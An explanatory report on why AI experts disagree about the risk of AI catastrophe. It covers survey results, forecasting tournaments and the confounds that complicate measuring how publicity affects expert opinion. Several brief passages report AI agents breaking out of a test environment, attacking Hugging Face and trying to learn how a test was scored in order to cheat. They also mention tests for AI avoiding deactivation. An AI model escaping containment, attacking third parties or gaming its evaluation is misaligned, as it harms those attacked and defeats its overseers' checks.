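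| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians, and the summary again leaves out the spread. But the table does show one way experts could disagree. If two experts accept both figures for 2100, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 60%, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 6.8%, ignoring anything in between. News about how fast AI is improving could widen or narrow that gap without changing what either expert thinks a powerful AI would do.

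But this can't account for much of the public dispute. Somebody who accepts these figures and is certain of rapid progress would still only reach 10%. Anyone who says 50% or 99%, or who stays near zero while expecting rapid progress, has to disagree about what happens once such systems exist. The panelists' written reasons show some of that disagreement. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident.

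Estimates were much higher for smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%, so before September the public thought such a disaster was less likely than the experts did.

Wave 10 ran from June 16 to July 7 and covered AI's benefits, such as longer lives and faster economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* appears to be the latest report from the panel. No published wave seems to show how the panel's members reacted to the autumn's publicity.

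### Prominent forecasters

Without panel results, the evidence from the autumn comes from people who spoke publicly, and they look united in their estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10%. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

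All four estimates are 10% or higher. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers gave an answer that high, so four researchers picked at random would all do so about one time in fifteen. The comparison is rough, since opinion may have shifted since 2024, and Hubinger's estimate covers only a decade while the survey set no deadline. Still, the most likely explanation for four such high estimates is the way these people came to public notice.

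Nanda and Irving appeared in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Its staff admit that the interviewees are not a representative sample. The staff approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety team members are over-represented. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews by the time of SMARTmania's report. Hubinger's estimate became news because it supported a post that was already famous. A researcher who thought the risk was 1% and saw no reason to say so that week wouldn't appear in any of these lists.

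Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive look much more divided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031 at the time, while Erdil has publicly argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI chose the two to illustrate a contrast, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't show how far apart experts typically are.

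Epoch AI also found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as accurately as those who expected it later. So a year of results that everyone could check gave neither group much reason to change its view.

### Has anyone linked the spread to attention?

No published study appears to compare how widely AI experts' estimates differ with any measure of attention, such as news coverage, web searches or the hours experts spend on the subject. The closest survey finding is about how high the estimates are. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people worry or because worried people think about it more.

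Correlating the four AI Impacts surveys with an index of newspaper coverage wouldn't help much, because a correlation across four points must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. LEAP will have more waves, but its first ten include very few repeated questions.

The institute could still learn a lot by asking the same people the Wave 9 catastrophe question again and publishing the spread of answers for both dates. It would have to be careful about attributing any change to Coxon's post, because real events also made the news between June and September. On June 12, two days after Wave 9 closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to SMARTmania, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they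 could cheat.

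## Do AI experts agree more after studying the arguments closely?

When AI risk makes the front page, most people spend a few minutes on it. Some researchers have paid people to study it for weeks, or surveyed them before and after they heard the arguments. If experts disagree mainly because some don't know the arguments, the participants' views in these studies should have ended up much closer together.

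### Four months of paid debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialized in AI and others in dangers such as nuclear war. They forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good explanations.

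By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Both groups had spent months with a financial incentive to make their best case, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

Part of the gap came from different expectations about AI progress. When the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The 0.38% figure comes from a separate survey.) That is still a third of the AI experts' 3%, even though the experts were allowing for the chance that such AI would arrive later or never.

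The tournament was a weaker test of close study than its length suggests, because participants had 59 questions to cover, only some of them about AI. One superforecaster recalled that the debate stages lasted nearly three months but yielded little after the first two weeks. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and this participant couldn't get them to look closely at why it might be real. Another participant said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion.

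Some superforecasters may have stayed skeptical because they knew less about AI. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, compared with $65 million for the experts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably cost at least $60 million to train.

The experts' estimates may also have been influenced by earlier ones. The institute gave participants a list of seven previous estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Numbers like these can strongly influence answers. Members of the public put the risk of extinction at 5% or at one in 15 million, depending on how the institute presented the question. The two groups also had different social ties. Among the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

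### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute's next project, in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 experts in the field who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. Each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group.

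The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Under this definition, a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI control wouldn't count.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
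|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds. To raise a typical skeptic's estimate to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That would take nearly eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

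Some of the narrowing had little to do with the debate. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public began paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Presumably they expected this attention to lead to more precautions. The attention moved their estimates towards the skeptics', and in Chiang's model, alarm that leads to precautions also pulls estimates together. The three explanations are rare direct evidence of publicity changing experts' estimates, but they are only people's accounts of their own reasons.

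Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups also started from different comparisons. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Neither group lacked facts that the other could supply. People who know the same history can disagree about which part of it resembles AI, and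 they will then interpret new evidence differently.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because the question changed both the period and the list of harms, it is hard to say which change mattered more.

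The disagreement about probability also affected priorities less than one might expect. One skeptic in the collaboration considered a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. In the earlier tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among several threats to humanity.

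### How much a near-term test could settle

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI systems. The question was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

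The calculation requires each person's estimate of how likely the event is, and what they would believe if it happened and if it didn't. Here is an invented pair whose gap is similar to the real pair's.

| | Chance of the event | Risk estimate now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 30% | 25% | 32% | 22% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | | 24 points | 26.5 points | 21.5 points |

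Taking the average of their two probabilities, the event has a 20% chance of happening. The expected gap afterwards is then

$$0.2 \times 26.5 + 0.8 \times 21.5 = 22.5 \text{ points}$$

The test would close 1.5 points of the 24-point gap, or about 6%. For the institute's typical pair, the gap would fall from 22.7 points to an expected 21.48, a drop of about 5%.

This figure is an average, so it can hide large changes of opinion. In the invented example, bad news widens the gap and good news narrows it. If both people gave the event the same chance, these effects would cancel out, because a consistent person can't expect to become more or less worried on average. The expected gap would stay at 24 points however dramatic the event was, as long as the concerned expert remained the more worried one.

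A near-term test can therefore close the gap on average only if the two sides make different predictions about the near term. The low figure of 5% suggests that they expected fairly similar things before 2030, or that their disagreements about that period had little bearing on their forecasts for 2100. People could still change their forecasts after seeing the result. Other questions might also close more of the gap, since the 5% comes from questions that 22 people thought of in eight weeks.

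Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their estimates by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would see such a change as a sign of important new evidence, rather than because they want to fit in.

### How soon capable AI arrives, or what it does

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by giving forecasters scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasters estimated the probability of each scenario, then predicted economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming rapid progress.

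If Cunningham is right, economists should give different probabilities for rapid progress but similar forecasts of its effects. The researchers checked this by extending the split between uncertainty and disagreement from two parts to four. The table shows the results for economists.

| Source of variance | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
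| Disagreement about the outcome, given the pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement makes up 16.4% of the variance in the growth forecasts, and nearly all of it is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy. Disagreement is much larger in the labor force forecasts, and nearly all of it is also about these effects. In their written explanations, economists differed over how quickly businesses would adopt AI and whether new jobs would replace lost ones.

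The method probably understates disagreement about AI progress, because it combines slow and moderate progress into one category. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. But separating the two categories probably wouldn't reverse the result. The median growth forecasts were 2.0% a year under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, so moving 43 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The middle half of economists' overall growth forecasts ranged from 2% to 3%.

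Karger and colleagues also point out that two economists may have pictured the same scenario differently. One might have imagined excellent software and clumsy robots, while the other imagined both working well. Their different growth forecasts would then count as disagreement about economics, even though they partly disagreed about AI. The researchers think this effect is small, because the written explanations showed that people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction. They also left out 11% to 21% of the economists' answers on each question because the probabilities didn't fit together.

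These forecasts concern growth and employment, and may not divide people in the same way as forecasts of catastrophe. The main points of dispute in the adversarial collaboration included how fast AI would progress, what goals it would develop, and how society would respond. If experts' views on AI risk follow the economists' pattern, news that AI is improving faster than expected could bring their timelines together but leave them divided about the danger.

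### What newcomers learn

Most people in the institute's projects already had a view on AI risk, or a well-practiced way of forming one. Newcomers might respond differently. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before audience questions.

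For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents chose among seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

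| How much people already knew about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The less people knew beforehand, the more their estimates rose. The sticky-information model roughly predicts this, since people who have already taken in the evidence have nothing left to update on. But the model also predicts that newcomers will catch up with people who already know the arguments. At Harvard, the more and less familiar attendees started with similar estimates, and after an hour of shared information the less familiar ones were more worried.

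The result for experts is much weaker. The ten experts were self-described, and only two changed their answer. Two people who change their minds will both move down one time in four, even if each is equally likely to move up or down. Even the newcomers' shift may be partly due to the setting, because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and may have felt some pressure to agree. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

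Field also found a modest link between familiarity with AI safety concepts and worry about AI. About 21% of respondents had a good or fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would share intermediate ones. Of those familiar with it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

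The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squared, that means the two share only about 5% of their variation. If this is typical, teaching everyone the vocabulary of AI safety would leave most of the disagreement in place, even if familiarity does cause worry.

Studying the arguments closely may not make AI experts agree more. About a tenth of the respondents to Field's survey were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through the Cambridge fellowship that hosted it. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Part of the link between familiarity and worry could therefore exist because people who are already worried choose to work on safety.

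Field's experiment is a more direct test, because respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading a short passage. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the three passages that warned about advanced technology had much the same effect as the news article that didn't mention extinction. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect and can't show what longer study would do.

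### Seeing what colleagues think

Experts might also agree more if they saw one another's reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their colleagues' answers and explanations, and answer again. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts completed all three. To qualify, they needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

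The study reports the experts' final answers but doesn't compare how much they disagreed in the first and last rounds, so it can't show whether the feedback brought them closer together. They still disagreed a good deal at the end. Their typical ratings of expected harm were similar, but they gave very different probabilities for the worst outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks like cybercrime.

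The comments on misalignment that experts read before the final round resemble the views of Field's two camps. Some experts cited evidence that AI systems can already deceive, while others said that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values built into the model. Both groups were AI risk specialists, so unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

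The experts agreed more readily about who would suffer. The study counted a rating as a consensus if most answers matched the median and at least 90% were within one point of it on a five-point scale. Experts reached a consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This difference is probably real, because the rule is harder to meet at the top of the scale, where only two of the five options are within one point of the median, than in the middle, where three are.

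Even if the study had compared its rounds, the result would be hard to interpret. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. But an expert who sees a chart of colleagues' answers and moves their own answer towards the middle may be deferring to them without having learned anything.

### Which explanations the studies support

The evidence suggests that ignorance explains some of the disagreement, mostly among people who have spent little time on the subject. Among people who know the arguments well, differences in interpretation and starting assumptions are a better explanation. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed even when they were all told to assume the same level of AI progress, which also supports this explanation.

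However, the strongest evidence that study doesn't produce agreement comes from people who were unlikely to agree. The institute chose participants for the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed strongly, and it recruited the concerned group through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Suppose that careful study leads nine in ten experts to estimate the risk at about 5% and leaves the tenth at an extreme. A project that recruited only people at the extremes would find that study changes very little, even though most experts had come to agree.

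Selection could also explain part of the small fall from 25% to 20%. If people's estimates vary from day to day, a group chosen for high estimates will include some people who were more worried than usual when they joined, and they will tend to give lower answers later.

The most informative people to test would be the many machine-learning researchers who give low estimates of AI risk and haven't read much about it. A study could survey a random sample of them, pay half to spend 30 hours on the best arguments from both sides, and then survey everyone again. If ignorance is the main source of disagreement, the paid group's estimates should end up closer together than the others'. If the two groups end up equally divided, or the paid group splits into camps, publicity that leads more experts to study the arguments probably won't settle the question.

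## What besides attention could explain a change in expert disagreement, and how can it be ruled out?

Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI catastrophe again and finds the experts more divided than in June 2026. Jacob Coxon's thread would be an obvious explanation, but not the only one. AI also improved a great deal over those months, some panelists may have dropped out or changed jobs, and employers may have changed what their staff felt free to say. Any of these could widen the spread of answers even without the publicity, and some could narrow it enough to hide an effect the publicity did have.

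### AI keeps improving

New AI abilities attract news coverage and also give experts a reason to change their risk estimates. Coverage and expert opinion can therefore move together even if neither affects the other.

The common cause, AI capability, is improving fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure it by the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the long-run doubling time at about six and a half months (196 days). At the newer rate, the horizon would grow almost sixfold between two surveys that ask a panel the same question nine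 months apart.

Such measurements change forecasts directly, without any need for press coverage. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on January 14, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

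The same measurement can change forecasts and make the news. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the main result, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An index of news coverage would count that article and a panel would record the new forecasts, even if the article hadn't caused them.

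A little algebra shows which way this biases a study. Let $\beta$ be the true effect of attention on disagreement, $\gamma$ the effect of each step of AI progress, and $\delta$ the extra progress that usually comes with one more unit of attention. A study that ignores progress will, on average, estimate

$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

Suppose attention has no effect, but each doubling of the time horizon widens the spread of estimates by 4%. The time horizon doubles 3.3 times a year at the recent pace and 1.9 times a year at the older pace. If coverage was heavy in the fast year and light in the slow one, attention would seem to widen the spread by about 6%. If each doubling instead narrowed the spread by 4%, attention would seem to narrow it by about 6%. So the direction of the bias depends on whether experts agree about what new abilities mean.

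The usual remedy is to include a measure of progress in the analysis alongside attention, but people dispute which measure is right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in real work. By Naam's estimate, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also thinks the gap is growing. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, which have answers a computer can check, so both sets of figures could be accurate. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows fast progress on real work too. Agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

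Even people who trust the time horizon can't measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. A control this noisy removes only part of the bias. An analyst should at least repeat the calculation with both METR's series and the companies' figures, and trust the result only if it appears in both.

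Experts' own opinions about AI progress would be a poor control, because publicity may change those opinions too, and adjusting for them would then remove part of the effect being studied. Comparing events would be cleaner. A resignation can bring heavy coverage with little new evidence about what AI can do, while a technical result can bring new evidence with hardly any coverage. If the spread of estimates changes after resignations but not after technical results that got little coverage, attention is the better explanation.

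### Experts make the news

Disagreement can also cause attention. Suppose 100 experts all put the risk at 10%, until five see something that raises their estimates to 60%. The standard deviation goes from 0 to 10.9 percentage points. The five then resign, write essays and give interviews, so coverage rises. Anyone who compared coverage with the spread of opinion would wrongly conclude that publicity had divided the experts.

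Something like this may have happened in 2026. Zvi points out that people with inside information were warning loudly about short timelines well before METR's assessment came out. Their beliefs had changed before they began giving those warnings.

This bias usually makes attention look more divisive than it is, because a dissenter is more newsworthy than many experts who still agree, as coverage of climate contrarians suggests. It can also make attention look more unifying than it is when the agreement itself is news. The 2023 statement on extinction made headlines because so many prominent people signed the same sentence, and a study that started just before it might wrongly conclude that the headlines caused the agreement.

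Leaving the public speakers out of the panel helps here too. In the example, the spread among the other 95 experts stays at zero, which is correct. But this method fails if some of their colleagues saw the same evidence and kept quiet. Researchers should therefore also test whether the spread in one wave predicts the amount of coverage before the next. If it does, at least some of the causation runs from disagreement to coverage.

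### Who is in the sample

Take two camps of experts whose estimates average 5% and 20%. If 70% of a sample belongs to the lower camp and 30% to the higher one, and a later sample is split evenly, the standard deviation between the camps goes from

$$15\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} = 6.9 \quad \text{to} \quad 15\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 7.5 \text{ points}$$

although nobody has changed their mind. If the higher camp keeps growing until it makes up 70% of the sample, the figure falls back to 6.9. A growing minority therefore biases a study towards finding that experts have moved apart, and a growing majority towards finding that they have come together. Differences within the camps dilute the effect. With a standard deviation of 5 points inside each camp, the total would go from 8.5 to 9.0, a rise of 6% instead of 9%.

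The mix of specialties among experts does change. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring and partly because existing researchers switched to that work. Growth picked up after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Safety researchers tend to be much more worried than other people in industry, so a survey that recruits by specialty would have drawn on a different group in September than in January. Some of the researchers who switched had presumably been worried for years.

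Reweighting can correct for this. If an analyst gives the second sample's lower camp a weight of 70% and its higher camp 30%, the standard deviation returns to 6.9. But the weights must depend on things that news can't change, such as the year of a person's first paper or the country of their first degree. If publicity had instead persuaded 20 people in every 100 to switch camps, weighting by camp would erase the effect that the study was meant to measure.

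Grace and colleagues expanded their survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and checked whether the new venues had affected the results. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the new venues probably didn't cause the change between the surveys. This check can't detect a change in who publishes at the original two venues.

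A panel survey avoids this problem by following the same people, but it measures only changes in those people's opinions. If publicity attracts thousands of worried newcomers to AI research, the profession becomes more divided even if nobody changes their mind, and a panel would miss this effect of attention.

### Who chooses to answer

The mix of researchers who answer surveys may change even if the profession stays the same. The worry about the AI Impacts surveys is that researchers who fear AI are keener to reply. If 37% of all researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad, and they became one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else, their share among respondents would be 47%. That happens to be the share that Grace and colleagues found with their plainest wording in 2023.

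AI Impacts replies that its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that human extinction didn't come up until the third page of questions. It offered about $50 and sent many reminders, which in 2022 raised the response rate from 8–9% to 17%. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. AI Impacts also varied the logos and affiliations on its 2022 invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic difference in who replied.

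Its best argument rests on respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no strong reason to take part because of the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

This is good evidence that selection doesn't explain the 5% median. It's less useful for studying disagreement, because the median can stay the same while the answers spread out. AI Impacts also defends each survey's estimate at one date, but a study of attention needs the bias to be the same at every date, which is harder to believe. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and a vague invitation conceals the topic less well each time the results make the news. The press reported the 2024 results in September 2026, so many more researchers will now recognize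 the survey and guess what it asks.

The direction of the bias depends on who stops replying. The spread of estimates will seem to grow if indifferent people with middling estimates drop out, but it may seem to shrink if only skeptics do. The known gaps in response rates are small. Women were only two thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond in 2023, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since women were only about a tenth of the people invited, the survey probably overstates the spread only slightly.

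AI Impacts itself suggests paying a random group of respondents much more than $50 and seeing how the answers change. If the extra money brings in people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, the difference between the groups shows how much the usual non-respondents would have changed the result. Researchers would have to repeat this in every wave, because non-response bias could change with the news.

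### How the question is worded

Small changes in wording can shift forecasts more than they change in a year. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability of human-level AI by certain years, and the other half for the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. In 2023, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 34 years, and the second group's in 17. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

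If two halves of a survey's respondents see different question wordings and their average answers differ by 17 years, pooling them adds a between-group standard deviation of 8.5 years. This has little effect on comparisons between waves if every wave splits its respondents in the same way. But if a survey used one wording in its first wave and both in its second, disagreement would seem to jump.

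The extinction question has the same problem. In 2023, 51% of those asked about extinction or disempowerment through a loss of control gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% of those asked about any cause within the next 100 years. The gap is probably too large to be sampling error, and it is as big as the fall between 2022 and 2023 in the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Anyone who compares two surveys with slightly different questions could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a trend.

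In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and related subjects to take a survey, and analyzed 4,260 responses. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they criticize Grace's survey for framing the subject around predictions of catastrophe.

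The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry most about fraud, which is certain to happen. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories for alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, general fears about safety, and human disempowerment add 8.6 points, although some answers could fall into more than one category. Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% raised existential risk, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

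The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024. Comparing the 3.4% with a survey from late 2026 would therefore cover more than two years of change, not a few months.

An open-ended question is still very useful because it shows what is on experts' minds before anyone suggests an answer, which is close to a direct measure of their attention. A panel survey could ask it first, then ask for probabilities. If publicity raised the share of experts naming extinction from 3% to 15% but did not change their probabilities, experts would be thinking about extinction more while disagreeing as much as before.

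If respondents repeat the 5% median because they have seen it in the news, the spread of answers will shrink even though nobody has learned anything about AI. Researchers can estimate this effect, called anchoring, by showing the earlier median to a random half of respondents. They should also keep the wording identical between waves and, where they use several wordings, report the spread for each separately.

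### Employers and reputations

Experts at AI companies may not say everything they think or know. In the O'Donovan survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They may be protecting their industry or know more about the technology, or companies may hire people who were already relaxed about it. The survey can't separate these explanations.

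Experts also differ in their access to confidential company evidence. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. So insiders can still disagree among themselves about evidence that outsiders lack.

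Insiders' access to unreleased models could also change expert disagreement, and the change could easily look like an effect of publicity. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August and September, and a third in September and October. An Anthropic researcher who became more worried in September might have been reacting to Coxon's thread or to a model that nobody outside the company could use. Either would move insiders away from outsiders and widen the spread. Researchers can address this by reporting disagreement separately among insiders and outsiders, then checking whether the gap between the two groups accounts for the change.

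Fear of standing out leads experts to hide disagreement, so if publicity makes it easier to speak, they might appear more divided even if their views haven't changed. But if an embarrassing post led a company to tighten its rules on what employees can say publicly, its experts would appear less divided.

Anonymous answers help, but an employee may doubt that a survey is truly anonymous. A list experiment avoids this problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI is at least 10% likely to cause human extinction". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of respondents hold the sensitive view, but nobody has had to reveal their own. If far fewer express that view when asked openly, people are holding back.

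The method is imprecise. With 200 people in each half and counts that typically vary by about one between people, the margin of error on that 40% is roughly 20 points either way. The method also measures only the share of experts who hold a view, so it can't show how widely their views are spread. It would work best as an occasional check on whether experts have become more candid.

### Designs that could isolate attention

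Each of these remedies deals with one problem. Some research designs deal with several at once by comparing experts who live through the same AI progress but receive different amounts of publicity.

**Matched panels.** Researchers could pair experts who have similar fields, careers and earlier estimates, but only one of whom heard a lot about a news story. Suppose the standard deviation rises from 20 to 24 points among those who heard a lot, and from 20 to 21 among the rest. The estimated effect of attention is then an increase of about 14%, from 21 to 24. This assumes that disagreement would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, which earlier survey waves can partly confirm.

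It is hard to find AI experts who missed a story as large as Coxon's, and those who did may be unusual. Researchers could instead compare the same experts' answers to different questions, by asking one panel to estimate the risk from AI and from nuclear war before and after the thread. If disagreement grew on both, the cause was probably something other than AI coverage, such as a change in how the panelists answer surveys.

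If big news breaks unexpectedly while a survey is open, researchers can compare the people who answered before it with those who answered after. This removes two serious confounds, because the wording is the same and AI hardly improves in a few days. However, people who answer promptly differ from those who need three reminders. Researchers can fix this in advance by sending invitations in random order over several weeks, so that who replies before the news is random. The monthly surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel stay open for about three weeks, so this would be easy to do there.

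The event still brings evidence as well as attention. If it is a lab's report of dangerous behaviour, the design measures the combined effect of both. A resignation or a viral essay would suit the design better because it would bring less new evidence.

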